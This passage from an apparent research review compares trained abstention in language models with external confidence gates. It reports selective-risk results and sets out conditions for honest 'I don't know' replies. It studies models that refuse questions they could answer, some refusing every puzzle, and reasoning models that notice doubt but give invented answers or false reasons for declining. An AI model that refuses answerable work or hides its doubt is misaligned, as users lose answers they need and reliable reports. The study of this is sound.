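Zhang and colleagues compare the two routes at equal coverage. If the trained model answers 727 of 1,000 questions, the gate releases the 727 answers with the highest confidence scores, choosing at random among ties at the cutoff. The method with the lower selective risk is better at that coverage. The comparison uses only the ranking of the answers, so the confidence scores don't need to be calibrated. It doesn't show whether 72.7% is a sensible coverage for a given error penalty.

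When coverage is fixed, a method can reduce selective risk in only two ways, by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues express this as an exact formula. Start with a model that answers all N questions and gets a share r₀ of them wrong. An abstention method then corrects F of the wrong answers, spoils B of the correct ones and replaces D wrong answers with abstentions. The number of errors left is

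r₀N − (F − B) − D.

Dividing by cN, the number of questions answered at coverage c, gives

selective risk = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × S.

A, the answering gain, is the net number of corrections per answer given, (F − B)/(cN). S, the withholding precision, is the share of abstentions that replace a wrong answer, D/[(1 − c)N]. Two methods that start from the same model and answer the same share of questions have the same r₀ and c, so any difference in risk comes from A or S. A gate doesn't change any answers, so its A is zero.

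Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After abstention training, it declines 30 questions, including 24 it used to get wrong. Among the other 70, training corrects three more answers than it makes wrong. That leaves 40 − 24 − 3 = 13 errors in 70 answers, or 18.6%. The formula gives the same result, 0.571 − 0.043 − 0.343 = 0.186. The table compares this model with three gates on the original model.

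| Method | Wrong answers among the 30 withheld | Net corrections | Errors in 70 answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained abstention | 24 | 3 | 13 | 18.6% |
| Gate with the same precision | 24 | 0 | 16 | 22.9% |
| Gate with higher precision | 27 | 0 | 13 | 18.6% |
| Gate with a useless score | 12 | 0 | 28 | 40.0% |

The gate in the second row is as good as the trained model at choosing what to withhold, but it still makes more errors. To match the trained model's risk without better answers, a gate would need a withholding precision of 90% instead of 80%.

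The formula scores every abstention by whether the original model's answer was right. If training teaches a model the date of the Tartu railway and the model still declines to answer, the abstention counts as good because the original answer was wrong. Withholding precision can therefore make a trained model look better at abstaining than it is.

### TruthRL against a gate on the original model

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate TruthRL model for each combination of model and dataset, using 5,000 or 10,000 questions from NaturalQuestions, PopQA or TriviaQA, and tested each one on other questions from the same dataset. The models answered without consulting any documents. The table compares TruthRL, trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with a semantic-entropy gate on the original model.

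| Model | Dataset | Coverage | Withholding precision: TruthRL | Gate | Answering gain of TruthRL | Selective risk: TruthRL | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | NaturalQuestions | 50.6% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 6.5 points | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | PopQA | 19.7% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 5.3 | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | TriviaQA | 72.7% | 86.2% | 86.8% | 6.1 | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | NaturalQuestions | 50.5% | 84.9% | 85.6% | 4.7 | 37.3% | 41.1% |
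| Qwen3 | PopQA | 20.1% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 1.2 | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3 | TriviaQA | 78.1% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 3.3 | 15.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama | NaturalQuestions | 77.5% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 6.6 | 33.6% | 40.5% |
| Llama | PopQA | 43.4% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 | 27.9% | 37.7% |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 90.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 2.8 | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| **Average** | | **55.8%** | **84.3%** | **84.6%** | **5.1** | **26.9%** | **31.3%** |

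TruthRL had lower selective risk than the gate in eight of the nine settings, and its risk was 4.4 points lower on average across all nine. But the gate's withholding precision was almost the same as TruthRL's on average and slightly higher in six settings. TruthRL's better answers lowered its risk by about 5 points, while its slightly worse choices about what to withhold raised it by about 0.7.

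Small differences in precision matter more when coverage is low, because the formula multiplies S by (1 − c)/c. Qwen3 answered only a fifth of the PopQA questions, so each point of precision changed the risk by about 4 points, compared with about 0.1 points at 90% coverage. TruthRL's precision on PopQA was one point lower than that of the gate on the untrained model. This outweighed TruthRL's answering gain, so the gate did better.

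The choice of gate also affects the comparison. Compared with a cutoff on mean log-probability, which had an average precision of 59.5%, TruthRL would seem to have learned a lot about when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about classifiers, that gains from learning to reject could come from a stronger classifier instead of better rejection.

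### Accuracy training followed by a gate

If TruthRL's advantage comes from its answers, ordinary accuracy training might provide the same benefit without teaching the model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their method TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They trained the three models on the same data with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then added a gate. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

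They compared this combination with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO. In their version of R-Tuning, the model answers and then states whether it is sure, and "unsure" counts as an abstention. Each row below gives the average selective risk over the nine settings, with both kinds of gate set to match the trained method's coverage.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy training, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
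|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Both gates on the original model already had a lower average risk than R-Tuning and UCPO. They did better than TruthRL only when combined with accuracy training. Accuracy training combined with the probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average over all 27.

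TruthRL's ten wins were all on Qwen2.5 and Llama. It won more than half of the comparisons on those two models, including all three for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Its average risk on the two models was 0.3 points lower than that of accuracy training with a probe. Accuracy training with a probe won all nine comparisons on Qwen3, by 5 points on average. Qwen3 was the only model with a built-in reasoning mode, and its replies could be up to 2,048 tokens long, while the other models were limited to 256. With only one such model, it's unclear whether reasoning explains the difference.

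Most of the differences on the other two models are too small to settle which method is better. At 50% coverage on NaturalQuestions, each method gives about 1,800 answers, so a risk near 40% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The comparison is more precise than this because both methods answered the same questions, but a second training run could also shift the results. The safest reading is that accuracy training followed by a good gate roughly matches TruthRL on two models and clearly beats it on one.

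Accuracy training lowered the risk in all 45 comparisons that used a probe. With semantic entropy, it raised the risk in 9 of 45 comparisons, 7 of them on NaturalQuestions. The largest increase was for Qwen2.5, whose risk at 14.7% coverage rose from 19.8% to 36.9%. A likely reason is that the trained model repeated its wrong answers more often, which left many answers tied at the highest possible confidence.

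Automatic grading probably did not favour either route by much. The grader agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 checked replies, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it marked a correct answer wrong. The reported risks are therefore probably somewhat too high for every method. The study also excludes questions on which at least one method gave an invalid reply. Most invalid replies came from the untrained models, so excluding these questions helps the gates on those models.

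### Abstention training and a gate together

An operator can also apply an external confidence threshold to a model that already abstains. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers that the TruthRL version of Qwen3 chose to give. On TriviaQA, this combination performed almost the same as accuracy training with a probe. On the other two datasets, it was competitive at low coverage and sometimes better, while accuracy training with a probe did better near the coverage TruthRL reaches on its own.

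Abstention training may therefore help even when a good gate is available, at least for an operator who wants few answers and low risk. However, the gate can only reduce coverage further, because there is no answer for it to release when the trained model declines a question.

### How far the abstention reward moves coverage

To change TruthRL's coverage, a developer has to retrain the model with a different reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues tested rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and in eight of the nine settings the three coverages were within 5 points of one another. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38.2% with the lowest reward to 45.5% with the highest, although a higher reward for abstaining should reduce coverage.

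In a wider test, Qwen2.5 answered nearly every question when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, although this reward implies a threshold of only 0.05. Further increases to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 had little consistent effect. If training divided the rewards by their standard deviation, that could help explain the sharp drop. In a group that contains only errors and abstentions, this step produces the same advantages for any abstention reward above −1.

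Coverage is sometimes easier to change. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama with the same three rewards and gave it documents, abstention on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, as the threshold rule predicts. The separate models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on mathematics also had a wide range of coverage. The abstention reward can control coverage in some settings, but a developer can't predict the result without running the training.

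### A learned selector against four kinds of reinforcement learning

Terven and colleagues compared practical versions of the two routes on Qwen3-14B, a larger model. For the external route, a learned selector and a calibrated P(True) gate scored the same answers from the untrained model. They tested trained self-assessment with four versions of reinforcement learning, in which the model saw a threshold in the prompt and could answer or reply "IDK". They trained the selector and each reinforcement learning version three times with different random seeds.

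The first version compared each response with the others in a group of four, and the second used groups of eight. The third kept groups of eight and showed every question at all three training thresholds, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. The fourth did the same but fixed the penalty at t = 0.75, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training. As before, a correct answer scores 1 − t and an error scores −t.

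| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with a stated threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Groups of four | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | −0.038 |
| Groups of eight | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | −0.036 |
| Groups of eight, all thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Groups of eight, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
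| Calibrated P(True) gate | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector scored 0.018 points per question higher than the P(True) gate (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), and it scored higher with all three seeds. On NQ-Open, the selector scored lower than always abstaining, and every version of reinforcement learning scored lower than the selector.

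The study did not plan to compare the selector and reinforcement learning at equal coverage, but the second version of the reinforcement learning model happened to answer nearly the same share of TriviaQA questions as the selector (31.0% and 30.9%). Its selective risk was 11 points higher. These figures are averages over two thresholds, and the selector's coverage changed much more between them. In a smaller test on 200 questions, coverage was also close at a single threshold, t = 0.75. The trained model answered 33.8% and got 29.6% of those wrong, while the selector answered 33.5% and got 10.9% wrong. Each run gave only about 67 answers in this test, but the gap is large.

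The third version of reinforcement learning had higher coverage than the P(True) gate and slightly lower risk, yet it scored lower. About 78% of its answers were correct, which earns points at t = 0.65 but loses them at t = 0.85, where it answered too often. The P(True) gate released only two answers at that threshold and lost no points. A method can do well on average coverage and risk and still fail to respond to the stated penalty. On the 200 questions, the selector's coverage fell from 45.7% at t = 0.6 to 1.3% at t = 0.95, while the third version's fell only from 29.8% to 24.5%.

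The experiment could not establish which of the four versions was best. Matching the reward to the stated threshold, for example, raised the score by 0.036 on average, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to +0.084. The score rose in two seeds and fell in the third.

The amount of training also differed. The selector learned from 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement-learning run used 504, because Terven and colleagues had halved the original number to save time. Each of those runs generated about 12,000 responses, whereas Zhang and colleagues used about 400,000, from up to 10,000 questions with five responses each over eight passes. The smaller amount of training could explain why trained abstention did so much worse against the selector than TruthRL did against its gates. The experiment by Terven and colleagues is good evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve with little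 training on one computer, but not of what it can achieve with more.

### Training a model to imitate a gate

If a gate follows thresholds better than a trained model does, a developer could train the model to copy the gate's decisions. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). The training examples stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 and told the model to answer only if its calibrated P(True) score was above that threshold.

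The trained model did not learn a consistent rule. It answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At t = 0.75 it answered 1% and scored 0.004 points per question, compared with 0.036 for a P(True) gate on the original model. Correct answers scored 1 point, abstentions 0 and errors −L. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the trained model's coverage from 1% to more than 90%.

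Training at four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, although at 0.75 the model still did no better than if it had always abstained. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, the original two-threshold training raised the score at t = 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, so the failure on OLMo does not show that models can't learn to follow thresholds.

Moon also found limits to the gate. In twelve versions of four open models, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" made the models decline about 91% of questions at t = 0.75. At the same coverage, P(True) had no clear advantage in choosing which questions to answer. The gate's clear gain came at t = 0.5, where the models answered 46% of questions instead of 7%. When Moon calibrated the gate on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, it scored below both the simple instruction and always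 abstaining.

The strongest result in favour of trained abstention comes from Mohamadi and colleagues. Moon reports that their models, each trained for a single penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. High penalties are also the hardest case for a gate, because it must use its score to select a small group of answers that are almost all correct.

### Training the score instead of the decision

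Training can also improve a gate by teaching the model to report better confidence scores. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the Brier reward does too little to separate the most confident answers, which matter most when an operator tolerates few errors. Their method, CARE, adds a reward based on how answers to different questions compare.

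For mathematics questions, the software pools 384 responses to twelve of them and finds the lowest confidence cutoff that keeps errors within a chosen limit. Correct answers earn points when their confidence is above the cutoff, and wrong answers when it is below. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a correct answer earns 0.04 points at a confidence of 0.7 and loses 0.04 at 0.3. Other rewards encourage the model to use a wide range of confidence values instead of repeating 0.8 or 0.9.

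Rodriguez and Rohrbach held risk fixed instead of coverage and measured the largest share of questions a system can answer with an error rate of at most 5%. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and compared CARE with the earlier Brier-based reports and with a separate classifier that judges the answers of a model trained for accuracy.

| Score | HotpotQA: coverage at 5% risk | Area under risk–coverage curve | Mathematics: coverage at 5% risk | Area under risk–coverage curve |
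|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 14.2% | 6.5 | 33.6% | 12.8 |
| Brier-based report | 34.7% | 6.1 | 0.8% | 19.3 |
| CARE | 74.7% | 4.4 | 42.4% | 12.5 |

Coverage at 5% risk exaggerates some of these differences. If a model gives 0.9 to all its most confident answers and 6% of them are wrong, a cutoff can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones, and coverage may fall to zero even though the ranking is otherwise good. The measure also uses the cutoff that works best on the test results, so an operator who sets one in advance should expect lower coverage. CARE and the separate classifier are almost equal on mathematics when compared by the area under the whole curve.

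*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains Qwen3 models to report confidence on answerable mathematics problems. As with the Brier-based reports, a threshold outside the model determines whether the model answers. Raising the threshold improved the accuracy of the models' answers, and what they learned carried over to unanswerable questions and other subjects.

### Other tasks

The comparisons by Zhang, Terven and their colleagues use answers of a few words, so their results may not hold for other tasks. A gate can also work well on one task and poorly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a gate based on the model's check of its own answer with one based on average log-probability. On science questions at 80% coverage, the self-check reduced the selective risk of a Qwen model from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions,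 it reduced the risk less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and two other models did worse with the self-check.

Semantic entropy, which matched TruthRL on factual questions, works less well on computer code. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) correlated several uncertainty scores with the share of tests that GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs passed. The correlation was −0.24 for semantic entropy, which only groups sampled programs as the same or different, and −0.62 for a score that also accounts for how much they differ.

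When a model searches for documents before answering, a wrong answer may come from a bad search result as well as a gap in the model's memory. Wei and colleagues found that TruthRL reduced errors with documents too, but their main comparisons do not include a confidence gate. *CalibraRL* (2026) also trains models to abstain when they work from retrieved documents. It uses the right and wrong answers in each group of responses to a question to estimate the chance that the model's accuracy on that question is below a threshold, and raises the reward for abstaining as that chance increases.

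There is some evidence that trained abstention carries over to a different kind of task. Wei and colleagues took a TruthRL model trained on factual questions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 84.6% correctly and 12.7% wrongly, and abstained on only 2.7%. Before training, the model answered 83.0% correctly and 16.3% wrongly. The R-Tuning version abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

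Zhang and colleagues suggest future tests on retrieval and on agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Agents would change the comparison most. A gate that checks only the final answer can't stop an agent from sending a wrong email halfway through a task. The gate would have to check every action, which multiplies the computation needed, while an agent trained to decline could stop by itself at any step.

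### Costs and adjustability

Trained abstention takes the least compute to run, because the model's reply needs no further check. The table compares it with gates applied to a model already trained for accuracy.

| System | Additional preparation | Extra work per question | How to change coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained abstention | None, if it replaces accuracy training | None | Train another model |
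| Probe | Fit a small classifier to graded answers | One small calculation | Move the cutoff |
| Semantic entropy | None | Ten more answers, then comparisons | Move the cutoff |
| Learned selector | Train an adapter on graded answers | One scoring prompt | Move the cutoff |
| Confidence report | An extra reward during accuracy training | A few more words, or a written analysis | Move the cutoff |

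The probe takes nearly as little compute to run as trained abstention and keeps the adjustable threshold, but it needs access to the model's activations. A separate classifier the size of the answering model takes far more compute, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach estimate that it doubles the compute for each question. Trained abstention saves little compute when the model reasons before it declines, because the reasoning takes most of the compute needed to answer.

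In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, the selector took much less time to train than the reinforcement-learning models. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, or about two hours each. The three selector runs took 1.9 hours, or about 38 minutes each, even though the selector used four times as many questions. Reinforcement learning is slower because the model has to generate new responses throughout training. A developer who needs three levels of caution would also have to repeat the reinforcement learning for each level, whereas one selector can serve all three.

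A gate also needs graded answers for calibration, though not many. Moon tested a P(True) gate on OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75 after calibrating it on different numbers of graded answers. With 100, the gate scored −0.042, worse than always abstaining. With 200 it scored +0.023, and with all 2,540 it scored +0.036. An operator who moves to a new kind of question could recalibrate such a gate with a few hundred graded answers.

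## What honest abstention requires

The threshold rule determines when a system should decline to answer, but not whether "I don't know" is true when the system outputs it. A gate can display those words after the model has produced the correct answer, and a model can learn to write them because training rewarded the phrase.

Truthfulness and honesty are different standards for judging such a reply. Speakers are truthful if they avoid saying false things, and honest if they say what they believe. Suppose the railway reached Tartu in 1876. A model that has firmly learned 1877 and says so is honest but not truthful. A model that guesses 1876 with no information and states it flatly has said something true, but has conveyed a confidence it doesn't have. Whether language models believe anything is disputed. In practice, researchers use a model's probabilities, activations or the consistency of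 its answers as a substitute for belief.

"I don't know" is a statement about the speaker's own knowledge. A system that gives this reply to every question never gives a wrong answer, but the reply is false whenever the system does have the answer. Honesty therefore rules out needless refusals as well as unwarranted answers.

Cautious wording isn't enough for honest abstention. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different answers, all wrong. ChatGPT began by saying that the letters can have different meanings in different contexts, then gave a fabricated phrase as one of the most common meanings. A user couldn't tell from that opening that the model had no reliable answer.

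### What developers ask of an unsure model

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means that a model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. An August update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

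OpenAI ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, but this doesn't set a confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking "vague". If a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, any error penalty above zero fits the ranking, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Specific rules are easier to test one at a time, but a description of character may give more guidance in unforeseen situations. thezvi also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

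A company's models may not follow the rules it publishes for them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec.

However, a developer needs something more specific than a general value to test whether an abstention is honest. The five conditions below cover when a system declines and what it then tells the user.

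### Declining when the answer is likely to be wrong

A system should decline to answer more often when its answer is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise a refusal carries no information, and the answers the system does give are no more reliable than if it had answered every question.

One could object that this condition demands competence rather than honesty. If someone firmly believes a wrong date and repeats it, they are mistaken but not lying. On this view, a refusal only has to follow the model's own confidence. Gemma partly met that weaker standard in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, where lowering its confidence made it decline more often. But its refusals barely improved the accuracy of the answers it still gave.

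The weaker standard isn't enough for a system that people rely on. Users take an answer as a sign that the system has good grounds for it, so they will be misled if its confidence is unrelated to correctness. A person may be unable to discover that their confidence is worthless on some subject, but a developer can test a system's confidence by grading a sample of its answers. Honest abstention therefore requires that refusals follow the system's confidence and that this confidence predict correctness on the kinds of questions the system will receive.

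### Giving the answers the system has

A system should also not withhold answers that it has good reason to trust. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that training can lead a model to do this. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and gave each copy a different penalty for errors. The copy with a penalty of 1 declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. Its error rate was below 2%, compared with about 15% for the copy trained without a penalty. The copy with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

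Selective answering was possible even at a threshold of 20/21, or about 0.95. The copy trained with a penalty of 10, which had the same starting point, earned 0.559 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, while a model that always declines earns 0.

The copy that refused everything may have been honest. If it never learned to solve the puzzles, "I don't know" was true. Making it answer would show whether it could solve them. The same test showed that the collapsed 1.5B model that Che and colleagues trained could still answer the easy questions it was refusing.

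A refusal can also depend on when training stops. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easier puzzles at about step 80, but only 10% by step 300. Refusal can also vary randomly from one attempt to the next. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the penalty-1 model again each time it declined a puzzle, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

These repeated attempts also show the main difficulty with the condition, which is that there is no sharp line between a language model knowing an answer and not knowing it. A model that solves a puzzle on the third attempt did not have the solution on the first. If a model gives the right year in six of ten samples, it has some information, but perhaps not enough to say that it knows. Any threshold strict enough to be useful will exclude some correct answers.

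The condition can require a system to release answers whose calibrated confidence is above the threshold in use, but not every correct answer. A trained model with no visible confidence score breaks the condition if it declines a recognizable group of questions but, when a developer makes it answer them, gets them right more often than the threshold requires.

### Taking the stakes into account

An 80% chance of being right is enough to answer a pub quiz question but not to recommend a drug dose. Mohamadi and colleagues also count the work of checking an answer as part of the harm from a mistake. A trivia answer may take milliseconds to verify, while a formal proof can take hours.

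Stated penalties had almost as little effect on GSM8K as on the medical questions. The eleven models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, hardly ever declined to answer, even when an error lost 100 points. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had no special advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner were among the models whose abstention rates stayed flat as the penalty rose, and accuracy sometimes fell.

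Training a separate model for each penalty works better. On the MATH problems, these models scored higher than a threshold applied to another model's reported confidence when errors were penalized, and about the same when they were not.

But it's debatable whether stakes have anything to do with honesty. A model that is 80% sure of the Tartu date has the same information however heavily errors are penalized. If it gives the date when the penalty is low and says "I don't know" when the penalty is high, it is describing the same knowledge in two different ways.

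This objection applies only to the wording of the abstention. A system can reasonably decline to give a drug dose at 80% confidence, but "I'm not sure enough to answer this safely" describes the reason better than "I don't know". The stakes should affect whether the system answers, but not the confidence it reports.

It also matters whose stakes the threshold reflects. A company may set a strict threshold to avoid complaints about errors, even if some users would prefer an uncertain answer to none. Telling users that a threshold exists would at least let them look for the answer elsewhere.

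A single score with a fixed penalty can't show whether a model meets this condition. On AA-Omniscience, where an error cancels out a correct answer, a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores zero, as does a model that declines every question. Telling them apart requires reporting accuracy, error and abstention rates together. Testing whether a model responds to stakes also requires several penalties, each stated in the question, as in an open rubric.

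### Giving the real reason

A system can decline a question about the Tartu railway for several reasons, and each reply makes a different claim.

| Reply | What makes it true | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The system has no sufficiently reliable answer | Ask another source |
| "The question has a false premise" | The question assumes something untrue, such as a railway that was never built | Correct the question |
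| "No one knows" | No reliable record of the date exists | Stop looking, or do original research |
| "You haven't said which line you mean" | The question fits more than one railway | Add the missing detail |
| "I am not permitted to say" | A rule forbids the answer | Ask someone to whom the rule does not apply |

Giving the wrong reason for abstaining can do as much harm as giving a wrong date. If a model hasn't learned the year but says that no one knows it, the model has made a false claim about the historical record, and the user may stop looking for a date that is in any local history. A model may also abstain because of an instruction. OpenAI lets developers direct how its models behave within their own applications, so a company could tell a model not to discuss a competitor's prices. If the model has the price in its context, it would be lying if it said "I don't know," but it could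 honestly say "I can't discuss that here."

The training methods described earlier give a model little incentive to state the right reason for abstaining. A three-way reward gives every abstention the same value, so a model that cites a false premise when it cannot recall a date can earn as much as one that says it cannot recall the date. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues also group different reasons together. Choosing "5", the option to abstain, could mean either that none of the other options was right or that the model could not tell which one was.

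There are two good objections to requiring a model to give its real reason for abstaining. First, the standard may be too high, since people often can't say accurately why they hesitated, and a language model's explanation is more generated text. Second, the real reason may reveal something private. A clinic's assistant that says "I'm not permitted to discuss this patient" has confirmed that the person is a patient.

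The clinic's assistant can avoid the second problem by giving no reason at all. "I can't help with that" gives the user little information, but it isn't false. The condition should therefore forbid false reasons but not always require a full explanation. This also weakens the first objection, because a model that can't identify the cause can decline without naming one.

### Questions that have no good answer

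The largest test of whether models recognize different reasons to decline comes from researchers at Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a collection of 20, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six groups:

- The answer is unknown, and no further detail would help.
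- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- The answer depends on personal views or experience.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The researchers created some of the questions with missing details by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its judgements matched the researchers' hand labels on 88% of a sample.

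The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A model that always declined would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high; the models' main problem was answering questions they should have declined.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest averages, but no model was best on every dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. More accurate models abstained better on the altered GSM8K problems but worse on questions whose answers had changed.

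Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, open models released at successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of questions, but it made the models worse at noticing missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention. Shi and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with a binary reward.

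These results concern models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are little evidence about the systems in use in late 2026. The scoring also leaves the fourth condition mostly untested, because the judge decided only whether a reply was an abstention. A plain "I don't know" counts as one even when the right response was to correct a false premise.

### Reasoning models that notice a problem and still answer

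Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, the subjects they had been trained to reason about.

Longer reasoning did not help with abstention. The researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning at points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it give a final answer. With more reasoning, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but its abstention did not improve on the altered GSM8K problems and got worse on another set of unanswerable mathematics problems. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

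When a model expressed doubt in its reasoning, its final answer often left that doubt out. The model would invent the missing information and give a definite result. If the written reasoning reflects what the model has detected, this is a clearer failure of honesty than an ordinary mistake, because the model presents an answer as settled after identifying a reason to doubt it.

However, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model has detected. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, precision fell, particularly for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. As a result, s1.1 could express doubt about a question it was able to answer.

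*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the missing step is expression, reporting that large reasoning models internally understand whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. That would explain why instructions can help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. They doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but its effect implies that some of the failure must lie in how the models choose their replies.

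### Who speaks when a gate declines

An external gate raises a different problem, because the model doesn't produce the words "I don't know". In the earlier example, the model answered 1876, but the user saw "I don't know" because the answer's calibrated confidence was 0.73 and the threshold was 0.75. The rule that replaced the answer only compares those two numbers, so its message is not a report of what the model knows about railways.

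One defence is that the speaker is the whole system, including the gate. Organizations often speak this way. A spokesperson may say "we don't know the cause yet" even when an engineer strongly suspects one, because the organization isn't ready to stand behind that suspicion. In the same sense, "I don't know" could mean that the system has no answer that passes the gate.

This reading is reasonable, but most users won't think of it. They will probably conclude that the system found no answer, when it found one whose confidence fell just below a threshold someone chose.

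"Answer withheld, low confidence" is more accurate. From it, the user learns that the system has a candidate answer and withheld it because of its score. "Low" is still questionable at 0.73, so "confidence below this service's limit" would be better. The service could also show a calibrated score, but showing the raw score of 0.98 would still mislead the user.

An operator may worry that users will demand the withheld answer, or trust it too much if they get it. The operator can still refuse to release it, and the accurate message gives a truthful reason for refusing. Rules about a model's behaviour, such as OpenAI's, don't directly apply to the gate's message, because software outside the model produces it. The operator chooses the wording and is responsible for it.

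An advantage of a gate is that its immediate reason for declining is always known, because the operator can check the record and see that a score fell below a cutoff. But the operator can't tell from the score why it was low. Ten samples might disagree because the model can't recall the date, because the question fits two railways, or because the railway never existed. A system with a gate can honestly report low confidence, but it needs another step to identify a false premise or a missing detail.

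### When training rewards the phrase

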